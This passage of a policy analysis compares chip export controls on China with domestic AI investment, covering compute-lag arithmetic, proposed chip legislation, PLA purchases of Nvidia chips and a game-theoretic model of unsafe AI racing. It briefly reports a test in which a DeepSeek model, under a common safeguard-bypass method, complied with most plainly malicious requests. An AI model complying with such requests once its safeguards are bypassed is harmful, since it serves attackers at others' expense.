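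Each of the four positions serves someone's commercial interests. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the White House in September 2026 to soften or remove the chip rules in the annual defence bill. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of raising profits at the expense of national security. ITIF discloses that its supporters include corporations. On the other side, Microsoft, which competes with Chinese companies for scarce chips, has backed a bill to serve American buyers first. American AI developers also gain if their Chinese competitors are short of compute. Universities would receive much of the money for renewal, and faster permits would help the companies that build data centres.

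### Does selling chips delay Chinese substitutes?

According to the dependence argument, Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will write their software for them. Huawei will then have fewer customers and less revenue for research, so its chips will improve more slowly, and China will remain dependent on a supply that Washington can stop. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes the same case, predicting that China will develop its own chips more effectively if it cannot buy American ones.

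The second step fails if Beijing decides how many foreign chips to admit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Chinese companies want 4 million AI chips a year and Chinese factories can make 1.5 million:

room for imports = 4 million − 1.5 million = 2.5 million

Beijing can let in up to 2.5 million foreign chips without reducing Huawei's sales, because they would meet demand that Huawei can't. China would have more compute, and its own chip industry would grow as fast as before. Beijing could let in fewer foreign chips as Huawei's output rose.

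Beijing's decisions since 2025 look much like this. Smith and Burack note that Beijing told companies not to buy two of Nvidia's weaker chips, including the H20, but didn't rule out importing the B30A, a stronger chip that no Chinese company could match. In July 2026 it was preparing to allow limited purchases of the H200. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reports that analysts thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working towards self-sufficiency. CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) reports that by November, hundreds of thousands of H200s were lying unused in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't let them in.

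Even Castro (2026), ITIF's president and a leading critic of the controls, writes in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that Chinese agencies and industry associations have often opposed a return to American suppliers after Washington eased its rules. He blames the controls for convincing them that China needed its own chip industry. If he is right, the controls were a mistake in 2022, but lifting them now might not undo the damage, because Chinese officials have little reason to trust Washington after it stopped the supply once.

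Software could still create some dependence. Even if Huawei sells every chip it makes, the best Chinese engineers may prefer Nvidia's tools, which would slow the improvement of Huawei's own. An article on Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that this dependence probably wouldn't last. It compares chips to generators, which a customer can replace, rather than to an electricity company, which controls the supply from day to day. Developers can use Nvidia's software today and run Chinese software on the same chips later.

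The same comparison undermines the third step. A chip in Shanghai keeps working after Washington changes its policy, so selling chips gives the United States influence only over future purchases. Renting gives it much more influence, because an operator in Malaysia can disconnect a customer within hours. A government that wanted Chinese developers to depend on it would rent them chips and refuse to sell any. Washington did nearly the opposite in 2026, when it licensed sales of the H200 in January and restricted rentals in November. Alibaba warned that the November rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), which suggests that Chinese companies were still willing to depend on the United States in this way.

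ITIF would combine open chip sales with strict machine controls, but the sales delay Chinese substitutes only when Huawei could make more chips than it sells and Beijing still lets Huawei's customers choose. Neither condition held in 2026. If the machine controls work, Huawei can't make many good chips, so there is little need to compete for its customers. If they fail, Huawei will be able to supply the Chinese market, and Beijing will have no more use for Nvidia.

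### Halving a rival's compute or doubling one's own

The formula used earlier to turn a compute gap into a lag also allows a rough comparison of the two policies. Suppose the frontier gains one power of ten of effective compute a year. That is close to recent experience, since McGuire finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, or 0.62 powers of ten, and shared improvements in technique add about 0.36. Halving a rival's compute then adds to its lag:

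log₁₀(2) ÷ 1 = 0.30 years ≈ 3.6 months

Doubling one's own compute also adds 3.6 months, because it changes the ratio between the two countries by the same factor as halving the rival's. Rhodium Group's stricter scenario for 2027 raises the American advantage from 6 times to 12 times, which gives an idea of how much enforcement a halving would take.

Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the United States had roughly 14 million. Halving China's total would mean denying it 1.4 million, while doubling America's would mean adding 14 million. The less compute a rival has, the more each chip it loses changes the ratio between the two countries' totals.

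The costs differ just as widely. Blocking the sale of 1.4 million H200s at $30,000 each would cost Nvidia $42 billion in revenue, but it would lose much less while other customers are waiting for chips. Adding 14 million H100-equivalents would take about 6 million of Nvidia's B200s, roughly as many AI chips as Nvidia was expected to make in all of 2026. At $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips, this would cost about $185–310 billion.

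| Illustrative comparison | Halve the rival's compute | Double one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Added lag | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| H100-equivalents | 1.4 million denied | 14 million added |
| Cost | Up to $42 billion in lost sales | $185–310 billion |
| Cost per month of lag | Up to $12 billion | $51–86 billion |
| Other benefits at home | Few | Compute for science, medicine and business |

The last row matters a great deal because a country that doubles its compute can use it for everything that computers do, and might want it even if it had no rival. Denying chips to China mainly delays China. The table therefore supports controls only for a government that cares most about its lead.

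Research offers a cheaper way to double effective compute. At the rate above, improvements in shared techniques double what developers get from each chip in about ten months. A public programme would have to bring forward ten months of the whole field's progress to match the halving of China's compute. Nobody has measured what that would cost, and the programme would add the full 3.6 months only if no one in China could use the results.

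### When controls fade and research leaks

A fairer comparison lets both effects change over time. Suppose that the rival gradually replaces what it lost, so that the control's effect halves every three years:

gain from controls after t years = 3.6 × 0.5^(t ÷ 3) months

Suppose also that the investment takes five years to work and then doubles the country's effective compute, but that half of the gain leaks abroad. In powers of ten, the rival gets half of the improvement too, which leaves the country ahead by:

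gain from investment = 3.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 months

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones, but they help identify which assumptions decide the result. The table shows which policy gives the larger lead if AI becomes decisive after two, five or ten years, meaning that a lead at that moment brings a large and lasting advantage. The figures in brackets are months of added lag, with the better policy's figure first.

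| Assumption changed | Decisive in 2 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Controls (2.3 to 0) | Investment (1.8 to 1.1) | Investment (1.8 to 0.4) |
| Control's effect halves every 8 years | Controls (3.0 to 0) | Controls (2.3 to 1.8) | Investment (1.8 to 1.5) |
| Four-fifths of the research leaks | Controls (2.3 to 0) | Controls (1.1 to 0.7) | Investment (0.7 to 0.4) |
| Investment takes 12 years | Controls (2.3 to 0) | Controls (1.1 to 0) | Controls (0.4 to 0) |
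| Investment takes 1 year | Controls (2.3 to 1.8) | Investment (1.8 to 1.1) | Investment (1.8 to 0.4) |
| Investment takes 1 year and nothing leaks | Investment (3.6 to 2.3) | Investment (3.6 to 1.1) | Investment (3.6 to 0.4) |

The date when AI is expected to become decisive has the largest effect. Someone who expects that by 2028 has little use for a research programme that produces results in the 2030s, however good it is. Smith and Burack's "critical period" makes sense on that assumption. Jensen writes of a "long-term contest", and over ten years his preference for talent and research looks better in all but one row. Barath Harithas of CSIS describes planners who think that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, will dominate for a century. If there is no such moment and a lead is worth about the same every year, each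 year's results should be added together. Under the first row's assumptions, controls then stay ahead in total for a little over 13 years because they start working much sooner.

The kind of investment matters almost as much as the date. A power line to a data centre in Ohio can be useful as soon as the chips are connected, and it doesn't leak at all, while a published training technique may leak completely. CNAS expected that training one leading model would need about five gigawatts within five years, the output of five large nuclear reactors, and warned that data centres already faced long waits for a grid connection. Faster permits are closest to the case in the last row, though they would have to bring a great deal of compute online to double the American total.

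How fast the frontier advances doesn't affect which policy ranks higher in each case. If effective compute grew 100-fold a year, every figure would halve, but their order would not change.

In the table, the control's effect fades towards zero but never becomes negative. It would become negative if the controls eventually left China with a stronger chip industry than it would have had under free trade. That is plausible in the long run, because several studies found gains among Chinese suppliers. A negative effect would strengthen the case for investment at ten years but hardly change it at two.

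### Would dropping the controls pay for research?

Ending export controls would save the US government very little. If Congress abolished BIS and gave its $191 million to the National Science Foundation, the foundation's 2026 budget of $8.75 billion would grow by about 2%. Commerce has also left most of its CHIPS Act research money unspent, so a lack of money hasn't held that programme back.

Selling chips could bring in more. *The Nvidia way* cites an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that H200 sales to China might earn Nvidia $10–15 billion a year. The government's quarter would come to:

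0.25 × $10–15 billion = $2.5–3.75 billion a year

That is 29–43% of the NSF's budget, and could pay for a lot of research if Congress chose to spend it that way. So far the money has been far less, because Beijing let in few chips and Nvidia then stopped shipping them. The revenue also comes with a cost to the lead. At $30,000 a chip, sales of $10–15 billion would give China 330,000 to 500,000 H200s a year. Adding 500,000 to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents it could use at the end of 2025 would shorten its lag by:

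log₁₀(3.3 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 0.07 years, or a little under a month

A government that plans for the 2030s might well think $3.75 billion a year of research is worth the chip sales that would fund it, but if it can borrow, it doesn't need those sales. The sum is about 1% of what taxpayers would pay under the most expensive option for doubling the country's compute, and less than Samsung's planned Texas plant could receive from the chip tax credit alone. The obstacle to more public research is political, and granting export licences wouldn't remove it.

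Companies might also spend part of the revenue from extra sales on research, but Nvidia already returns far more to its shareholders than it would earn in China. Shifting to investment could also save things scarcer than money, especially the time of Commerce officials who handle both licences and subsidies, and the patience of foreign governments.

### Where the policies support each other

When chips are scarce, a control can increase the supply to American buyers, who get the chips that Nvidia can't sell in China. Based on the two countries' compute at the end of 2025, sending McGuire's 3 million H200s to American data centres instead of Chinese ones would lengthen China's lag by almost five months. Nearly four of those months would come from China not having the chips, and only one from Americans having them.

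Subsidies can compensate companies that lose sales because of export controls, since each subsidised factory needs machines. ITIF accepts that restricting equipment sales hurts American and allied toolmakers, and says governments should help them grow in friendly countries. This compensation suits chip designers poorly, since Nvidia, which has lost more Chinese sales than any other company, doesn't need help.

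Controls on chipmaking equipment also give a country time to build factories at home. Harithas calls controls "one half of a paired strategy", in which they limit China's compute while investment at home and partnerships abroad increase America's. The strategy works best when controls lose force slowly, because factories and research take a long time. A ban on finished chips weakens as Huawei's output grows or smugglers find new routes. A ban on EUV machines could stay effective well into the 2030s, so a factory started now could be producing chips while China still lacks the tools to match them.

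Better security makes public spending on research more valuable to a government that wants a lead, because less of the gain leaks abroad. In the illustration above, half of it did. CNAS's proposals for guarding models and data centres would lower that share without restricting the sale of any product. They can't stop published research from spreading, and a government that tried to stop it would lose much of the benefit at home.

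Some writers would add a third policy, helping American companies sell AI abroad. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* treats this as a complement to controls, and CNAS (2025) quotes its researcher Janet Egan calling for "trusted partnerships around the world" alongside protecting the frontier. Sales to friendly countries can replace some of the sales lost in China, which makes strict controls easier for industry to bear.

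### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Congress considered the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers a right of first refusal on advanced chips. A chipmaker would have had to offer a chip to buyers in the United States before it could get a licence to export it. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) adds that the seller would also have had to fill its outstanding American orders first and couldn't have offered foreign buyers a better price.

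The GAIN AI Act's sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, called it "simply an American first amendment". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, supported it as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. Nvidia, which was then developing the B30A chip for China, and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also opposed it and urged senators to remove it, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025).

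Critics had two main objections to the GAIN AI Act. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compared it to the abandoned AI Diffusion rule and pointed out that it would also cover older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warned that foreign buyers would put less effort into negotiating and offer less if they knew an American buyer could take over the deal at the last minute. That would lower the value of American chips everywhere outside the United States.

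The size of the bargaining problem depends on how scarce chips are. The law would have done the most good during a shortage, when the right of first refusal would have moved many chips to American buyers and Nvidia could still have charged a high price. Once chips were plentiful, it would have done mainly harm, because few Americans would have used the right and foreign buyers would still have faced the uncertainty.

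The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, but the House version didn't include it. That December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) reported that negotiators were expected to leave it out of the final text, and it never became law. But Banks's office says the administration put the measure's core principles into the January 2026 rule on the H200, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders.

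Banks then wrote a successor bill, described in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). It would ban exports of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. For less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports wouldn't undermine American supply or take up factory capacity needed elsewhere. American buyers would lose the explicit right of first refusal, and officials would decide whether supply was sufficient.

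On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach this bill to the 2027 defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the House text published five days later contains all three bills and that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days. Most Americans also seem to support strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, with 57% in favour and 36% opposed in a survey cited by IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

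### Where the policies get in each other's way

Controls work against investment when they reduce the revenue that pays for private research. So far this loss has mattered more for ordinary exporters than for Nvidia. The other conflicts between the two policies concern allies, people and trade negotiations.

An American programme to build chips at home depends on foreign companies. TSMC and Samsung own several of the subsidised factories, and all of the factories need ASML's machines. Controls also require help from those companies' home governments. ITIF complained that the AI Diffusion rule would have limited chip imports by 120 countries, including Israel, India and Singapore, while Washington was asking many of them to limit their ties with China. A government that resents such a limit may be slower to police smuggling, and its companies may prefer to invest elsewhere.

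The conflict over researchers is sharper, because one government office can want to recruit a person whom another considers a security risk. Jensen reports that over 57% of doctoral candidates in computer science and mathematics at American universities were born abroad. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. When Commerce applied this principle to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company's foreign employees needed an exemption. As controls cover more technology, laboratories more often have to choose between employing foreign staff and working on the frontier. Controls on large chip shipments avoid this problem almost entirely, so a government could keep them and still welcome foreign researchers.

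Governments can offer to loosen export controls in exchange for concessions in trade talks. McGuire thinks Beijing refused the H20 to obtain better chips, and Washington suspended one of its own rules in 2025 to keep buying rare earth magnets. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed President Trump not to make concessions on chips as he met Xi Jinping in September 2026. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the rule on rented chips came out in November, just before another planned meeting, while the Treasury and Commerce secretaries publicly disagreed about chip exports.

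A control that Washington imposes and later trades away can be worse than none. Chinese companies start building factories for substitutes when the supply stops, and they keep them when it resumes. The United States would then have encouraged a competing chip industry without limiting China's compute for long. Investment is harder to bargain away, since Beijing can ask for H200s but can hardly ask TSMC to close a factory in Arizona. But a control can be useful because a rival will make concessions to end it, as long as officials know in advance what they want in return. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop the president from trading away controls on the most advanced chips for 18 months, but would still allow bargaining over the H200.

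## Do these policies make military AI and an AI race more or less dangerous?

Washington first justified the chip controls on security grounds, as a way to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons and military planning and to delay frontier models that could help a government hack its enemies or fight a war. Limits on bulk supply do little to keep AI away from China's armed forces, because a military laboratory can do useful work with a few dozen chips. They do more to delay frontier models, but a longer American lead makes AI safer only if the United States uses the extra time to work on safety.

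### What China's armed forces have tried to buy

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish some of their purchasing requests. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on thousands of AI-related documents from the past three years. Hundreds of the requests were for advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory wanted sixteen H100 chips to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which can help in hiding vehicles from sensors or finding them.

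For *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, studied more than 3,800 military and government purchasing records from 2019 to 2025. The A100 appears in 177 of them and the H100 in 58, though some of the A100 records may predate the October 2022 ban. In 2024, a military cyber unit required its new servers to run a password-cracking program. The largest contract was worth about $55 million, or 1–2% of the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. It was for a computing cluster at the National University of Defense Technology, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2015.

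Other counts are smaller. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026.

These records are uncertain evidence of what the PLA has, because a request doesn't prove a delivery and the most sensitive purchases may never appear in public. Many of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick read also required Chinese technology, and they say they can't judge how widely the PLA uses American chips. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids to supply military-linked organisations on the Entity List, but the records didn't show that every deal included Nvidia products.

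### Why sixteen chips can be enough

Nvidia's spokesman replied that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the purchasing documents show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. That is a good point about training frontier models, but most of the military work in these documents is much smaller.

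The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s planned to use two existing Chinese models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters. Stored as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, those parameters fill:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold the model and sixteen could run eight copies. But training a model like Grok 4 on those sixteen chips would take about 2,500 years at 40% of their top speed.

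Even very good enforcement would leave enough chips for work on this scale. ChinaTalk estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled. If the United States had stopped 99% of them, about 4,500 would still have arrived, 80 times as many as C4ADS counted. The PLA can also rent time on chips, which can stay in a civilian data centre. WireScreen found a $2.8 million military contract for time on a Chinese company's chips.

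Controls that name only military buyers are even less effective. CSET argued in an earlier report that Washington should restrict chips by their technical features instead, because the PLA buys through intermediaries and gets ready-made AI systems from universities and private companies. BIS has done that since October 2022. WireScreen found that the controls caused failed tenders and supplier shortages and pushed suppliers into using shell companies, but did not end military access.

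Many weapons don't need AI chips. In the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won't affect PLA immediately*, Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing military think tank, said that the PLA's active weapons mostly use ordinary 45- and 28-nanometre chips. Chinese factories can make these chips.

### Delaying the models that a military borrows

Chinese companies, not the government, build the country's best AI models, and the PLA adopts them. In 2025 its units asked for systems based on DeepSeek's models to translate documents, analyse flight paths and command groups of uncrewed vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing Chinese companies with chip controls would also slow the PLA.

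This is plausible for future systems, but export controls can't take away a model that anyone can already download. An officer who needs translation, for example, can keep using last year's DeepSeek model. The delay matters more for hacking, where the newest models can do things that slightly older ones can't. In the browser test described earlier, the best American models often took full control, while Kimi K3 never did.

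Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses its Mythos Preview model as an example in its policy paper *2028* (2026). With access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have exploited flaws like these before anyone fixed them.

A lead in hacking is therefore valuable mainly as time for repairs. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a similar head start, in which selected defenders get a powerful model before its public release. It helps only if they finish their protection before an adversary finds a substitute. Commey assumes that each side has a constant chance of finishing at any moment. If the model also stays unreleased, this gives:

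chance that defenders finish first = rival's average time ÷ (rival's average time + defenders' average time)

Suppose that defenders need six months on average to repair important software. If the rival needs seven months to catch up, close to the measured gap between American and Chinese models, the defenders finish first 54% of the time. If controls stretch the rival's time to a year, that chance rises to 67%. If the rival still needs seven months but the defenders need only three, it rises to 70%. Public money for software repair could therefore protect a country about as well as five more months of lead, and it would also protect against criminals and other governments.

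### The safety argument for a lead

Anthropic also argues that a wide American lead would make AI development more careful, because when Chinese labs are close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing. The company thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped smuggling, overseas rentals and distillation, and tightened the controls on chipmaking machines.

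Anthropic adds that who leads in AI matters for safety. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In a CAISI test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

Anthropic would profit from its own advice, because it competes with Chinese developers for customers and chips. It also wants Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal. Its stake in the outcome doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the numbers carefully. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes the company's policy papers for unfounded confidence.

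The 12-month figure looks optimistic for chip controls alone. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China, compared with about 7 times at the end of 2025. By the rough formula used earlier, that would add:

log₁₀(11 ÷ 7) ≈ 0.2 years, or a little over two months

A seven-month lag would grow to nine or ten months. The rest would have to come mostly from blocking distillation, whose effect is unknown.

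### Spending the lead on speed

An AI leader with a year to spare can test its models for longer or build the next one sooner. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American laboratories keep releasing much stronger models and their lead keeps growing. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, but the scenario does not describe the laboratories slowing down for safety work.

After agreeing with Xi Jinping in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Widening a country's lead won't produce more safety rules if its government treats every rule as a threat to that lead.

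In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Abiri argues that giving up oversight trades lasting protection for a lead that disappears within months, and that clear rules often help companies innovate.

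Abiri's evidence that leads in AI disappear is weak. He cites a performance gap that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but this may only mean that the test became too easy. The vote does support his main point, because fear of China was a strong argument against regulation even though the United States was already ahead. Abiri and Anthropic agree that this fear discourages safety rules. Anthropic expects a wider lead to ease it, while Abiri wants governments to stop accepting it as a reason to deregulate.

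Chip controls also do not affect the race among American AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for customers, and a company that delays a release for safety tests may lose business to an American rival long before a Chinese one catches up. Only rules that bind all of them, or an agreement among them, can relieve that pressure.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the problem into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety costs speed, so the team with the highest score wins:

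score = capability − s

A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. That gamble is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The leader therefore keeps the follower from gambling as long as:

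s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, or s ≤ Δ ÷ e

In the model, the leader takes as much care as it can without losing. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ ÷ e, where Δ is the size of the lead and e is the level of enmity, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

| Lead (Δ) | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 0.8 | Risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
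| 0.4 | 20% | 50% | 60% |

A longer lead makes the race safer, while more enmity between teams makes it more dangerous. Adding teams also makes it more dangerous, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities can increase the risk. In one example, two teams have full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average risk rises to 67%, because teams that can see they are in a close race choose lower safety levels.

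Governments usually know how their own laboratories are doing, so the more relevant change is learning about the rival. In the model, this can raise or lower the average risk. If skill matters much more than cutting corners, with capabilities between 0 and 4 and full enmity, learning the rival's position raises the average risk from 8% to 23%. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and enmity of 0.5, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

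### Controls and investment in the model

Chip controls widen the lead by holding the follower back, but they can also increase enmity. If they doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at 60%. If enmity rose by a smaller proportion than the lead, the controls would make the race safer. Nobody can measure enmity between governments or convert a seven-month lead into a value on the model's scale, so we can't use the model to tell whether the controls have made the race safer.

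Investment at home can widen a country's lead while provoking its rivals less than export controls do, since a power station in Ohio takes nothing away from China. It makes the race safer only if the results don't leak and China doesn't match the spending. If the trailing country invests more than the leader and closes the gap, the race becomes more dangerous.

Safety research is an exception. In the model, making AI safer always slows development, but better ways to test and control AI could reduce that delay for everyone. If such research leaked to China, the United States would lose little and both countries would face less risk. A government that cares about accidents as well as its lead should therefore publish safety research even while it guards other results.

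The model simplifies by assuming that the leader uses its whole lead to improve safety, which critics of the safety argument doubt. It also assumes that teams judge the danger correctly, gain nothing from releasing products early and can't negotiate.

### Chips and the 2026 talks

An agreement could lower enmity or limit how much risk each side takes. Anthropic thinks Beijing is most likely to cooperate when the American lead is large. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms are already weakening chips as a lasting chokepoint, so the controls give Washington less bargaining power than it thinks. If so, Washington should trade the controls soon or not plan to trade them at all.

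Washington and Beijing made modest progress in 2026 while most of the controls stayed in force. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), from China's state news agency, describes the same two commitments. Neither account mentions a concession on chips.

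The November rule on rented chips was a clearer test because it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Before the meeting, he had said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

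So the controls haven't destroyed the trust needed for small agreements. The promise on military decisions also covers systems that chip controls can't, because it applies to a system running on sixteen chips as much as to one running on 100,000. But inspectors can't easily check whether a commander really made a decision, and the promise requires neither side to give up any computing power. A limit on training large models would require much more trust, because each government would have to let the other verify what its data centres were doing. The two leaders disagreed on this subject in Shenzhen, where Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Common limits would most constrain the country that is ahead, so each leader's position suits his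 own country.

There is little sign that Washington has used chips as leverage for AI safety. It has exchanged chip-related concessions for rare earth magnets and a share of Nvidia's revenue, and it can't offer those same concessions again for a safety agreement. The same officials also handle both trade and AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September AI discussions as part of trade consultations. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Negotiators will therefore soon have another reason to exchange any chip concessions for gains on tariffs or minerals instead of AI safety.
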